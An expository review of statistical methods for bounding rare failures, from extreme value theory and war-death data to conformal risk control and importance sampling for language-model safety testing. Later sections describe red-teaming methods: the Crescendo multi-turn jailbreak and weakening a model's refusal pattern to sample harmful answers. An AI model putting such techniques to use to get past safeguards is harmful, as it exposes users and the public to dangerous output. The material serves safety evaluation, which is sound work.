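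### Quantiles, CVaR and extreme value theory

Testers can bound a quantile of the losses instead of the average. A quantile is a level that losses exceed only with a given probability, so one use in 1,000 causes a loss above the 99.9% quantile. Suppose the largest loss in 2,995 trials is $10,000. If testers count any larger loss as a failure, they have seen no failures, and the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that no more than one use in 1,000 causes more than $10,000 of harm. In general, testers need about 3/q trials to find a level that no more than a fraction q of losses exceed, at this confidence level.

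A bound on a quantile of the losses works for any distribution, however heavy its tail, because it places no limit on the losses above that quantile. The bound would be the same whether those losses averaged $11,000 or $11 billion. It is useful for deciding how much cash to keep for refunds, but it could leave out the catastrophe completely.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, does take those losses into account. It is the average loss in the worst cases, up to a chosen fraction such as one in 10,000. In the Pareto example, one loss in 10,000 exceeds about 4,300 units, and the average of those losses, the CVaR, is about 47,600 units. Two systems with the same quantile can therefore have very different CVaRs.

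But CVaR is itself an average, so testers cannot put an upper limit on it without assuming something about the largest losses. Calibration procedures that control CVaR in machine learning therefore usually assume a bounded loss. Estimates of CVaR also use less of the data, since only 100 of 10,000 recorded losses are in the worst 1% and only one is in the worst 0.01%. If no loss can exceed B, the company's 3,000 clean requests limit expected harm to B/1,000, but they limit the CVaR for the worst 1% of requests only to B/10, because all the violations could fall within that 1%.

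Extreme value theory uses the large losses in a sample to estimate the chance of still larger ones. It relies on a theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan. For many distributions, once a loss exceeds a high threshold, the chance that it does so by more than w is approximately

(1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The parameter σ sets the scale of the excess losses (it is not the σ of the variance limit), and the shape parameter ξ measures how heavy the tail is. The average is finite only if ξ is below 1, and the variance only if ξ is below 1/2. The Pareto example has a ξ of 1/1.1, or about 0.91. An analyst chooses a threshold, fits ξ and σ to the losses above it, and uses the fitted curve to estimate the chance of losses larger than any yet observed. A higher threshold improves the approximation but leaves fewer losses to fit.

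With k losses above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k. In the Pareto example, 100 such losses would typically give a 95% interval for ξ from about 0.53 to 1.28. The average excess over the threshold is about 2σ at the lower end of this interval and infinite at the upper end, while the true average is 11σ. To show with 95% confidence that the average is finite, the analyst would need about 1,200 losses above the threshold, which means recording about 120,000 losses if only 1% are that large.

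Extreme value theory doesn't require a known maximum loss, but it assumes that the pattern of losses just above the threshold continues beyond the data. If a separate mechanism could cause a far larger loss but has not yet done so, the fitted curve will miss it, as a sample average would. If every loss in a test is zero, the analyst also has no tail to fit, so extreme-value forecasts for language models need a graded score instead of a pass or fail.

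### Deaths in war

War has a long enough record for this analysis. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) collected data on 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people. They fitted the extreme-value curve to the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths and estimated a ξ of about 1.5, with a standard error of 0.12. Taken literally, that estimate implies an infinite average death toll.

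No war can kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb capped deaths at 7.2 billion, the world population in 2015. They scaled up past death tolls in proportion to population growth, then transformed them so that small tolls barely changed and those close to the cap stretched towards infinity. This let them fit a curve with no upper limit and convert the result back into deaths. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths after scaling, the average in the data was 17.7 million. The average implied by the fitted curve, called the "shadow mean", was 36.9 million, about twice as high.

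The estimate of ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of tests that randomly dropped up to 10% of the large conflicts. But no conflict in the data killed more than 19% of the people then alive. With the published values of ξ and σ, more than half of the shadow mean comes from conflicts deadlier than that, so the shadow mean depends on the curve keeping its shape where there are no observations.

Historians also disagree most about some of the largest events. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) reports that estimates for the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China range from 10 million to 70 million total deaths. One widely used dataset records about 111,000, because it counts only battle deaths and covers only part of the conflict.

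Cirillo and Taleb used their results to dispute the "long peace", the claim that war has declined since 1945. They found that conflicts with at least five million deaths, not scaled for population, were on average 93 years apart, and argued that 60 years without one is too short to show a decline. If such wars occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of going 60 years without one is about 52%.

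Michael Spagat and Steven Pinker replied in the magazine *Significance* in 2016. According to Fagan and colleagues, the two objected that concluding nothing changed after the Second World War requires directly comparing the periods before and after it. Fagan and colleagues then searched two datasets of battle deaths for dates at which the distribution of war sizes changed. They found changes around 1910 and 1950, and others in the 1830s and 1994.

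Pinker and Taleb disagree more about the trend in war than about the tail of war sizes. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a response to an essay by Taleb, Pinker points out that his book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, which Taleb was criticising, spent a dozen pages on that thick tail. If the distribution did change around 1950, an average fitted to 2,000 years of wars may be wrong for the present. But a fall in the number of wars would not lower the maximum number of deaths in the next one.

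### When uncertainty about the tail dominates

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that uncertainty about the tail can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. In Weitzman's model, the logarithm of future consumption, or material living standards, follows a normal distribution whose spread an analyst must estimate from limited data. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a Student's t distribution, whose tails are much heavier than a normal distribution's.

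Weitzman combined this with the standard assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. If consumption is C, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. As C approaches zero, this value grows without limit.

Suppose consumption falls by a factor of e^y, where e is about 2.7. If the t distribution has ten degrees of freedom, which corresponds to roughly ten observations, doubling a large y makes a fall at least that severe about 1,000 times less likely. But if η is 2, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to e^(2y), which rises almost 500 million-fold as y goes from 10 to 20. More extreme outcomes therefore add more to the expected value of a guaranteed extra dollar of future consumption, which is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it thin enough for the expected value to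 be finite. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem".

One objection is that the stakes are bounded, because people have a finite amount to lose and do not behave as though avoiding disaster had infinite value. William Nordhaus argued in 2011 that the theorem holds only under special conditions, and that its assumptions imply that society would pay unlimited amounts to avoid even a tiny chance of zero consumption. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange pointed out that an infinite value for the first guaranteed dollar does not justify giving up everything. Once that dollar is guaranteed, consumption can no longer reach zero, and the next dollar has a finite value.

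The result also depends heavily on the utility function. If the value of an extra dollar stays below some limit however poor people become, the expected value is finite. Robert Pindyck showed in 2011 that with such a limit, a heavy-tailed risk does not necessarily justify more spending than a thin-tailed one.

Weitzman accepted that a limit makes the answer finite, and his 2009 paper included one, based on the value people place on avoiding death. But the answer depends on where the limit is, and the data are little help in choosing it. Suppose losses start at 1 unit and have a ξ of 1.5, as in Cirillo and Taleb's data, and that any loss above a limit B counts as B. The average loss is then 3B^(1/3) − 2, so raising the limit from one million to one billion makes the average about ten times higher, from 298 to 2,998.

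This matters less when people know the ceiling fairly well. When Cirillo and Taleb raised their ceiling from 7.2 billion to nine billion deaths, the shadow mean rose by only 9%. But two experts might give figures a million times apart for the worst harm that an AI assistant's answer could lead to. With the same tail, their estimates of expected harm would differ by a factor of about 100, and 3,000 requests without a violation would not help settle which was right.

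## Calibration methods that certify machine-learning systems

The tests described so far bound the failure rate of a fixed system. With a calibration method, the developer instead chooses a target for the average loss and uses a sample of labelled cases to adjust the system to meet it. These methods work with any model because they change only how the developer uses its outputs. They all require a known upper limit on the loss in a single case, since no sample can bound the average without one.

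### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that adjusts a single threshold. Suppose the company's assistant handles refund requests, and a second model scores each request for how likely the assistant is to get it wrong. The assistant sends any request that scores above the threshold to a member of staff. A lower threshold sends more requests to staff and lets fewer wrong refunds through.

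To choose the setting, the company takes 3,000 past requests, called the calibration set. It lets the assistant answer all of them offline and has people mark the wrong refunds. Write Lᵢ(λ) for the loss from case i at strictness λ, which here is 1 if a wrong refund gets through and 0 otherwise. Write B for the largest possible loss, here 1, and τ for the target. The company picks the least strict setting at which

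[L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ τ.

The left side is the average loss on the calibration set after adding one imaginary case with the largest possible loss. If the target is one wrong refund in 500 requests, the losses over the 3,001 cases can total at most 6. The imaginary case accounts for 1 of those, so at most five wrong refunds may get through. If the assistant got 30 of the 3,000 real requests wrong, the threshold must catch at least 25 of them.

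The method guarantees that the expected loss on the next request is at most τ. The proof is short:

1. Put the calibration cases and the next case together. If the company could see all n + 1 losses, it could find the least strict setting at which their true average is at most τ.
2. The company cannot see the next loss, so it assumes the worst, B. Its chosen setting is therefore at least as strict as the one in step 1.
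3. The cases are exchangeable, so any of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the next one. At the setting in step 1, the expected loss on the next case is therefore at most τ.
4. A stricter setting never increases the loss, so the bound also holds at the setting the company chose.

Step 4 fails if a stricter setting can do more harm, for example because overworked staff start making mistakes. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target.

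One test of the method used a model that marks polyps in images of the gut, with a target of missing 10% of polyp pixels on average. Each of 1,000 random splits of the data gave 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. The average share missed was 9.87%, but the standard deviation between splits was 1.14 percentage points, so a single calibration could easily end up above 10%.

### The lowest target that calibration can support

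If every loss in the calibration set is zero, the corrected average is B/(n + 1), the lowest value any setting can have. If the target is below that, no setting passes, and the method defaults to the strictest setting available. The company must already know that this setting is safe, as it would if the setting made the assistant refuse every request. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues make this minimum a condition of the theorem, which requires a target above 1/(n + 1) for losses between 0 and 1.

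With 3,000 calibration cases, the lowest target for a pass-or-fail loss is one in 3,001. This floor applies to any method that lets the assistant answer after a calibration with no failures. Suppose 3,001 requests arrive in random order, and exactly one leads to a catastrophe unless the assistant refuses it. That request has a one-in-3,001 chance of coming last, in which case the calibration set contains no failures and the method allows the catastrophe. If the cases are i.i.d., the worst-case probability is about 2.7 times lower, because a system with a high failure rate would usually have failed during calibration.

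The floor also makes the method poorly suited to failures that nobody has yet observed. Suppose the company wants to limit weapon instructions, and none of the 3,000 calibration answers contains any. With a target of one in 1,000, every setting passes, so the method selects the least strict one, which in effect turns the filter off. With a target of one in 10,000, no setting passes and the assistant must refuse everything. The company cannot use these answers to choose a setting in between, because they contain no violations for a stricter filter to catch.

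### What each guarantee averages over

The floor of one in 3,001 is about a third of the one-in-1,000 ceiling from the rule of three because it carries a weaker guarantee. Conformal risk control bounds the expected loss, which is an average over both the next case and all the calibration sets the company might have drawn.

Suppose the assistant, without a filter, would produce weapon instructions once in 1,000 requests, and the target is one in 3,001. There is a 5% chance that 3,000 calibration cases contain no violation, in which case the company turns the filter off and runs at three times its target. The other 95% of the time, it might have to refuse everything, which causes no violations. The average across both outcomes is one in 20,000, well within the target, but that average does not lower the risk for a company that has just had a clean calibration and switched off its filter.

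Other methods give a guarantee about the setting actually chosen. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, calculate an upper confidence bound on the average loss at each setting. They choose the least strict setting such that it and all stricter settings have bounds below the target τ. With confidence 1 − α, the chosen setting's true average loss is at most τ.

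Their method still requires that the loss never increase as the setting gets stricter. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) removes this condition by running a hypothesis test on each setting. The test calculates how likely results as good as those observed would be if the setting's true average loss exceeded the target, and the method certifies the setting only if that probability is small enough.

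Testing many settings increases the chance that an unsafe one passes. The simplest correction divides α, the allowed probability of a false certification, by the number of settings. With 100 settings and 95% confidence, this raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 7.6/n when n calibration trials produce no failures. A developer can avoid this increase by fixing the order of the tests in advance, starting with the setting most likely to be safe, and stopping at the first setting that fails. If no setting passes, the method certifies nothing.

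| Method | What it limits | Averages over | Condition on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Expected loss on the next case | Calibration sets and future cases together | Has a ceiling and never rises with strictness |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | Average loss of the chosen setting, with confidence 1 − α | Future cases only | Never rises with strictness, and a valid confidence bound exists |
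| Learn then Test | Average loss of the chosen setting, with confidence 1 − α | Future cases only | A valid test exists, for which a ceiling is enough |

All three average over future cases, so the assistant could meet its target while failing often on a rare kind of request.

### Hoeffding's inequality and the exact bound

To certify a setting with confidence 1 − α, the developer needs a formula for the upper bound. A popular choice is Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any loss between 0 and 1. It puts the ceiling at

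observed average + √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

For 10,000 trials without a failure and 95% confidence, this gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.012, or one failure in 82. For the same data and confidence level, the exact zero-failure formula gives 0.0003, or one in 3,339. The ratio between the two bounds grows with the number of trials.

| Trials without a failure | Ceiling from Hoeffding's inequality | Exact ceiling |
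|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 45 | 1 in 1,002 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 82 | 1 in 3,339 |
| 1 million | 1 in 817 | 1 in 334,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 334 million |

This simple form of Hoeffding's inequality has the same margin for every average loss, so the margin must be wide enough for a system that fails half the time, whose results vary most. That margin is wider than necessary for a system that almost never fails, because its results vary far less. Reducing the ceiling tenfold takes 100 times as many trials with Hoeffding's inequality, but only ten times as many with the exact bound.

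Bates and colleagues include the simple form of Hoeffding's inequality only as an illustration, and say that developers should always use the exact bound for pass-or-fail losses. They also give a sharper version of the inequality, which reduces to (1 − p)^n when every observed loss is zero. The exact bound is based on this same quantity, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials when the failure rate is p.

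### A proposed certificate for regulators

The choice of formula matters a great deal for the two-stage certificate proposed in *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026). Levy and Perl observe that AI laws such as the European Union's AI Act require developers to show that high-risk systems are safe, but do not say how low the failure rate must be or how to measure it. Under their proposal, a public authority first sets an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions it applies to. The developer then has to show statistically that the system meets that rate, but does not have to reveal how the model works.

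The second stage uses a tool called RoMA. To test an image classifier, RoMA applies many small random disturbances to one image and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer each time. It fits a normal curve to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate how often a disturbance would cause a mistake. An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many images and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality.

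Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with a car's emergency braking system, borrowing aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, but report no measurements. They note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many images are needed to certify this limit at 99% confidence. Even if every image gets a perfect score, the test would need 2.3 billion billion images, which would take 6.3 billion years at a million a day. If each trial used a new image and a new disturbance, the exact bound would require 4.6 billion trials without a failure, which would take less than 13 years at the same speed.

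RoMA also assumes that scores follow a normal curve, which is hard to check at such low rates. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average of a normal curve. A sample of 10,000 scores would almost never include one more than five standard deviations out, so a sample that looks normal provides very little evidence that the curve holds for such rare events. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the scores are not normal, and that random sampling can miss a narrow region of catastrophic inputs.

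The evidence cited for the tool's accuracy when scores aren't normally distributed is a test on language models, in which it estimated 94.44% and the true value was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small for most purposes, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a probability of one in a billion.

The units in the example don't match either, because the limit is per hour while the test measures mistakes per disturbed image. If the car processes ten images a second, and misreading any one of them counts as a failure, one mistake per billion images could mean a failure every 28,000 hours.

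The proposal's first stage doesn't depend on any of this. Levy and Perl make a good case that the acceptable level of risk is a public decision, and that an authority should announce it before anyone runs a test. A developer could then check a system against a modest limit, such as one failure in 1,000, using the exact bound and a few thousand trials.

### How often language models pass

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested how often calibration works on ordinary language-model tasks. The study used eight datasets and six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were picking out names in text, answering factual questions, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting data into a fixed format. Kotte used up to six scores to measure the model's confidence in each answer. The system withholds an answer unless its score is above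 a threshold.

Kotte's certificates are of the high-confidence kind, although the title refers to conformal risk control. With 90% confidence, the average loss among the answers given is at or below the target. Kotte compared three ways to calculate the bound: Hoeffding's inequality, empirical Bernstein, which accounts for how much the losses vary, and a method based on betting. In the betting method, an imaginary gambler bets that the average loss is below the target, at odds that would be fair or unfavorable to the gambler if it were not. The method certifies the setting if the gambler's money grows tenfold.

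Each configuration is a combination of model, dataset, confidence score and error target.

| Error target | Configurations | Certified with Hoeffding | Certified with Bernstein | Certified with betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four targets from 5% to 20% | 716 | 51 (7%) | 72 (10%) | 80 (11%) |
| 30% | 179 | 42 (23%) | 35 (20%) | 41 (23%) |
| 40% | 179 | 57 (32%) | 48 (27%) | 55 (31%) |

At the four stricter targets, no certified configuration exceeded its target on the test data. When Kotte repeated the experiment with five random splits, one of the betting method's 409 certificates failed.

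Most configurations failed because the models made too many mistakes, and no formula could change that. Kotte proves a lower limit on how many answers a system must withhold. Let μ be the model's average loss if it answers everything, M the largest loss, and h the share of answers withheld. The answers given have an average loss of at most τ, and those withheld have a loss of at most M each, so

μ ≤ τ(1 − h) + Mh, and therefore h ≥ (μ − τ)/(M − τ).

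On one set of factual questions, the models were wrong 80% of the time on average. To meet a 10% error target, any system would have to withhold at least 78% of the answers, even if its confidence score ranked them perfectly. On the data-extraction task, where the average loss was only 3%, almost every configuration passed. More accurate models would pass more often on the other tasks too.

This limit matters much less for rare failures. If the company's assistant produces weapon instructions once in 1,000 requests and the target is one in a million, the formula requires it to refuse only about one request in 1,000. But the filter would have to pick out almost exactly the right requests, and the company would need about three million labelled cases to prove that it did.

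Kotte's second impossibility result applies to systems that receive feedback on an answer only if they give it. If the mix of questions can change in any way, no method that ever answers can guarantee to keep the error rate below the target. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 trials, and a method that adjusted the threshold as it went did no better. A monitor that was given the correct answer to every question, including those where it withheld its own answer, never exceeded the target in these trials.

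### Controlling the worst cases instead of the average

A target for the average loss can hide a few very large losses, so some researchers control CVaR instead. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, extend conformal risk control to do this. They use the fact that the CVaR for the worst fraction q of cases is the smallest value, over all cut-offs c, of

c + (average of the loss above c)/q,

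where a loss below c counts as zero. Any cut-off therefore gives a number at least as large as the CVaR. The developer fixes c in advance, replaces each loss L with c + max(L − c, 0)/q, and runs conformal risk control on the new losses.

Dividing by q also raises the lowest CVaR target the data can support. If every calibration loss is zero, the best choice of c is zero, and this minimum is B/(q(n + 1)). With 3,000 cases, that is about B/30 for the worst 1% of requests. For the worst one in 10,000, it is more than three times B, so the calibration provides no information.

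Yeh and colleagues also build the calibration into training, so that the model learns to perform well under the limit it must later meet. The developer then recalibrates the finished model on new data. On the polyp task, this method reduced the share of healthy tissue wrongly marked as polyps by an average of 23% to 42%, with the same limit on missed polyps.

In Yeh and colleagues' second experiment, an operator buys and sells electricity with a large battery, and the method limits the average loss in the worst 10%, 5% or 1% of cases. Its average performance, mainly profit, was 7% to 23% better than when they calibrated the model only after training. The losses stayed within the target, but the guarantee requires a ceiling on the largest possible loss. They took this ceiling from the training and validation data, in which no loss exceeded 100 at full scale. A larger price swing than any in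 those data could break the guarantee. The method also assumes that future cases are exchangeable with the calibration set and that each loss moves in only one direction as the setting changes.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, drop the assumption of exchangeability. Their method adjusts the threshold after every case, making it stricter when losses in the tail are too high and less strict when they are low. An adversary may choose each case after seeing the current threshold. After T cases, the CVaR of the losses that actually occurred is at most

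τ + C/√T,

where C is a constant that does not depend on T. The method still needs a known ceiling on the loss, a safe fallback such as refusing to answer, and a measurement of the loss after each case.

The guarantee is asymptotic because the extra term disappears only as T grows, and C is very large for small tails. For the worst 1% of cases, the main term in the paper's bound stays above the largest possible loss for the first 6.5 million cases, so until then the guarantee rules out nothing. For the worst one in 10,000, the main term stays above that loss for about 625 trillion cases, which would take 1.7 million years at a million cases a day.

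The method can work much faster than this in practice. Chen and colleagues used it to filter toxic answers from a small language model and to divide money between shares and government bonds from 1991 to 2025. The CVaR stayed close to the target in both tests. But they looked at the worst 10% to 25% of cases and left the first 100 rounds out of the results.

Neither method rules out an early catastrophe. Chen and colleagues' method can only adjust after a loss has happened, and its guarantee allows the first case to cause the largest possible loss. The calibration by Yeh and colleagues applies from the first case, but it limits an average. If one case in a million causes the largest possible loss B and the rest cause none, the CVaR for the worst 1% is only B/10,000. Either method could still meet its target after such a loss.

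### Conversations with many turns

A conversation gives an attacker several chances to cause a failure. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) calculates a lower bound on the chance that a model stays safe throughout. If the chance of staying safe in each turn is at least p, whatever happened in earlier turns, then the chance of staying safe over k turns is at least p^k.

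To improve on this, they sort conversations into a few groups by content and estimate the chance of staying safe within each group and when moving between groups. The bound then uses the worst path through the groups, instead of assuming that every turn is as dangerous as the most dangerous one. The table below shows the results for LLaMA-2, an older open-weight model. The last column comes from separate tests with Crescendo, an attack that begins with harmless questions and gradually escalates.

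| Turns | Simple bound on staying safe | Improved bound | Measured under Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 36% | 55% |
| 10 | 8% | 13% | 38% |
| 15 | 2% | 5% | 28% |
| 20 | 1% | 2% | 22% |

The best of the six models, GPT-4o, had a bound of 55% for five turns and 32% for ten. The bound still falls as turns are added, but more slowly with the improved method. Liu and colleagues prove that no general method can beat the simple bound without some extra structure of this kind.

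The formal guarantee covers only an attacker who changes up to five characters in a given message, so it doesn't cover Crescendo. The models did better than the bound under Crescendo, which is encouraging but proves nothing about other attacks that rewrite the whole message.

The number of samples also limits what the method can show. Liu and colleagues used 100 samples for each group. If all 100 were safe, the 95% lower confidence bound on the chance of a safe response would be about 97% per turn and 55% over 20 turns, even for a perfect model. To show that a 20-turn conversation has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of a failure, testers would need to show that the failure rate is at most about one in 20,000 per turn, which takes about 60,000 trials without a failure.

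### How close the certified rates come to catastrophic-risk targets

The error targets in these experiments were all far above the rates that engineers require for catastrophic failures. The strictest was 1%, for missed polyp tissue, which is ten million times one in a billion. Kotte's strictest target was 5%.

Certificates for a single question are weaker still. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, has a model answer the same question repeatedly and lets it reply to the user only if the sampled answers show that its error rate on that question is below a limit. The experiments used a limit of 40% and at most 40 samples. Even 40 correct answers would only show that the error rate is below 26%, because the bound relies on Hoeffding's inequality and allows for stopping at any time. The bound also needs at least 17 correct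 answers to certify the 40% limit, but the paper reports an average of 9.3 for its easy questions, so those certificates may not have the stated 95% confidence.

The researchers chose these targets to suit tasks on which models often make mistakes. The same methods can certify much lower rates, but because of the floor they need much more data. Suppose the company wants the expected number of weapon violations in its first year to be at most 0.01, which also keeps the chance of any violation no higher than 1%. The target is then one violation per 36.5 billion requests. Conformal risk control would need 36.5 billion labelled calibration cases, or 100 for every request the assistant will answer that year.

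The exact bound needed about 300 per request for 95% confidence. The threefold reduction comes from averaging over calibration sets, so the company would give up the assurance that its own set was not an unlucky one. If it used its 3,000 cases to certify the lowest possible target instead, the guarantee would still allow an expected 122,000 violations in the first year.

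## Experiments that provoke or extrapolate rare failures

If a system fails once in a million uses, testers who try it at random will need a million trials on average to see one failure. They can learn about such failures sooner by making them more common. For example, they can search for the situations most likely to cause a failure, or test a less safe version of the system. They can also measure how close the system comes to failing and extrapolate. Each method needs fewer trials but relies on an assumption about where the failures are, or about how they relate to failures that are easier to observe.

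### Searching for failures

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested two kinds of agent in simulation. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more episodes than training to have a 95% chance of seeing one fall.

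To find failures faster, they trained a neural network to predict from the starting situation how likely the agent was to fail. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used records from earlier in its training, when it was weaker and failed more often. The search drew many starting situations at random, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives medians across five agents of each kind.

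| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure with guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Reduction in time, including training the predictor | 27-fold | 61-fold |

The predictor only has to identify the most dangerous situations, not estimate how often the finished agent fails. If a weaker agent fails 100 times as often in the same situations, it provides examples of failure 100 times as fast. But if the finished agent fails in ways that the weaker ones never did, the predictor will direct the search to the wrong situations.

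A simpler search reran the situations in which an agent had failed during training, and it had a similar problem. It found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents because that agent had learned to handle all of those situations, although it still fell from other starting positions.

Developers of language models now run similar searches, called automated red-teaming, in which one model writes prompts meant to make another misbehave. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that these searches show where a model fails but not how likely the failure is in ordinary use. To estimate that likelihood, testers must correct for having focused on the prompts most likely to cause failures.

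### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes this correction by reweighting. As before, let u(s) be the share of situation s in real use and t(s) its share in the test. This time the testers deliberately choose a test in which dangerous situations are common. If fᵢ is 1 when trial i fails and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate in real use is

(1/n) × Σ fᵢ × u(sᵢ)/t(sᵢ).

A failure in a situation that is 500 times as common in the test as in real use therefore counts as only 1/500 of a failure. On average, the estimate equals the true rate, because the t(s) in the weight cancels the probability t(s) with which the testers drew the situation. This holds only if the test includes every situation that could cause a failure in real use.

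Suppose that one in 1,000 requests to the company's assistant is about poisons, and that the assistant answers 1% of these, and no other requests, with dangerous instructions. Its true violation rate is then one in 100,000, and 3,000 random requests would probably produce no violations. If the testers instead draw half of their 3,000 requests from those about poisons, they can expect 15 violations among these 1,500. Each violation has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is 15 × 0.002/3,000, which is one in 100,000. Random testing would need 1.5 million requests to produce 15 violations, 500 times as many as this test uses.

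Uesato and colleagues used their predictor in this way to estimate failure rates, aiming for a 95% chance that the estimate would be within a factor of three of the true rate. This took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the driving agent, a 14-fold speed-up, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, a 34-fold one. They could check the estimates because they were able to simulate enough random episodes to measure the true rates: 5 million for driving and 20 million for the humanoid.

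These speed-ups are much smaller than the 198-fold and 3,100-fold gains in finding a failure, because a search can stop at the first failure, while estimating a failure rate requires sampling every important kind of failure. A manufacturer that wants to know a car's crash rate should therefore expect a gain closer to 14-fold. The gain may be even smaller for real roads, because the simulated situations differed only in the shape of the track.

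### Sampling from a less safe model

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce thousands of refusals and then a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always generated the most likely next word, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request.

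This brute-force test took more than three million answers per model. To need fewer, Angell and colleagues made a less safe version of each model. They compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, found a pattern associated with refusing, and weakened it. They could also blend the less safe version's word choices with the original's, or switch back to the original after the first few words. This kept the answers close to ones the original might give.

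They then sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. For example, if the original would write a harmful answer once in a million attempts and the unsafe version once in 100, that answer counts as 1/10,000 of a failure.

With 1,000 samples per request, most of the estimates agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy, and it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, an ordinary test of 500 answers would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

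The brute-force check is weak at these low probabilities. If a request has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, 10,000 samples will contain no harmful answers 37% of the time, and Angell and colleagues left requests with no harmful samples out of the comparison. For one request to a model called Phi-4, they estimated a probability of five in a trillion. At that rate, a direct check would need 200 billion answers, on average, to find a harmful one. The estimate could be far too low if the unsafe version rarely produces the harmful answers the original is most likely to give, and instead phrases its harmful answers in ways the original almost never would.

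A low estimate for one request is also a poor guide to the rates for similar requests. When another model reworded that request in 25 ways, the highest estimate among the rewordings was 1.5 in 1,000, or 300 million times the original figure. Ordinary sampling confirmed the large effect of wording. In a test of 100 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, 11% produced a harmful answer within 100 attempts, compared with 61% when the testers used the most dangerous rewording of each.

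The company could use this method on its own assistant, but outsiders could not, because building the unsafe version requires access to the model's weights. The estimates also depend on a judge, and reweighting cannot correct for harmful answers that the judge misses.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Another method, called splitting, breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. It needs a score that shows how close each trial came to failure. Suppose testers run 1,000 prompts and keep the 100 with the highest scores. They make small random changes to these until they have 1,000 prompts that all score at least as high as the lowest of the 100, in the same proportions as such prompts would occur at random. They then keep the top 100 again. After five rounds, the remaining prompts represent the worst one in 100,000. If 100 of the final 1,000 cause a failure, the estimated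 failure rate is

(1/10)^5 × 100/1,000 = one in a million.

This takes fewer than 6,000 trials, but it works only if prompts that cause failures are close to prompts with high scores. If the score measures how rude an answer is, for example, the early rounds will discard prompts that lead to polite instructions for a weapon. Splitting also needs intermediate scores to select which prompts to keep, and a plain pass or fail doesn't provide them, which is why Uesato and colleagues did not use it.

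Eshra and colleagues applied splitting to 12 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked for answers that run on far too long, which they scored by length. In the ten open-weight models, they also looked for endless repetition. Some estimates took as few as 200 trials. To define "random" prompts precisely, they used a separate model to help turn random numbers into strings of words. The resulting probabilities are useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts, but Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

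In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to the internal activations of very small language models instead of to their prompts. They estimated how often a model would produce particular words whose true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Earlier methods that applied importance sampling to prompts often estimated the probability of the rarest words as exactly zero, because the search had found no prompt that produced them.

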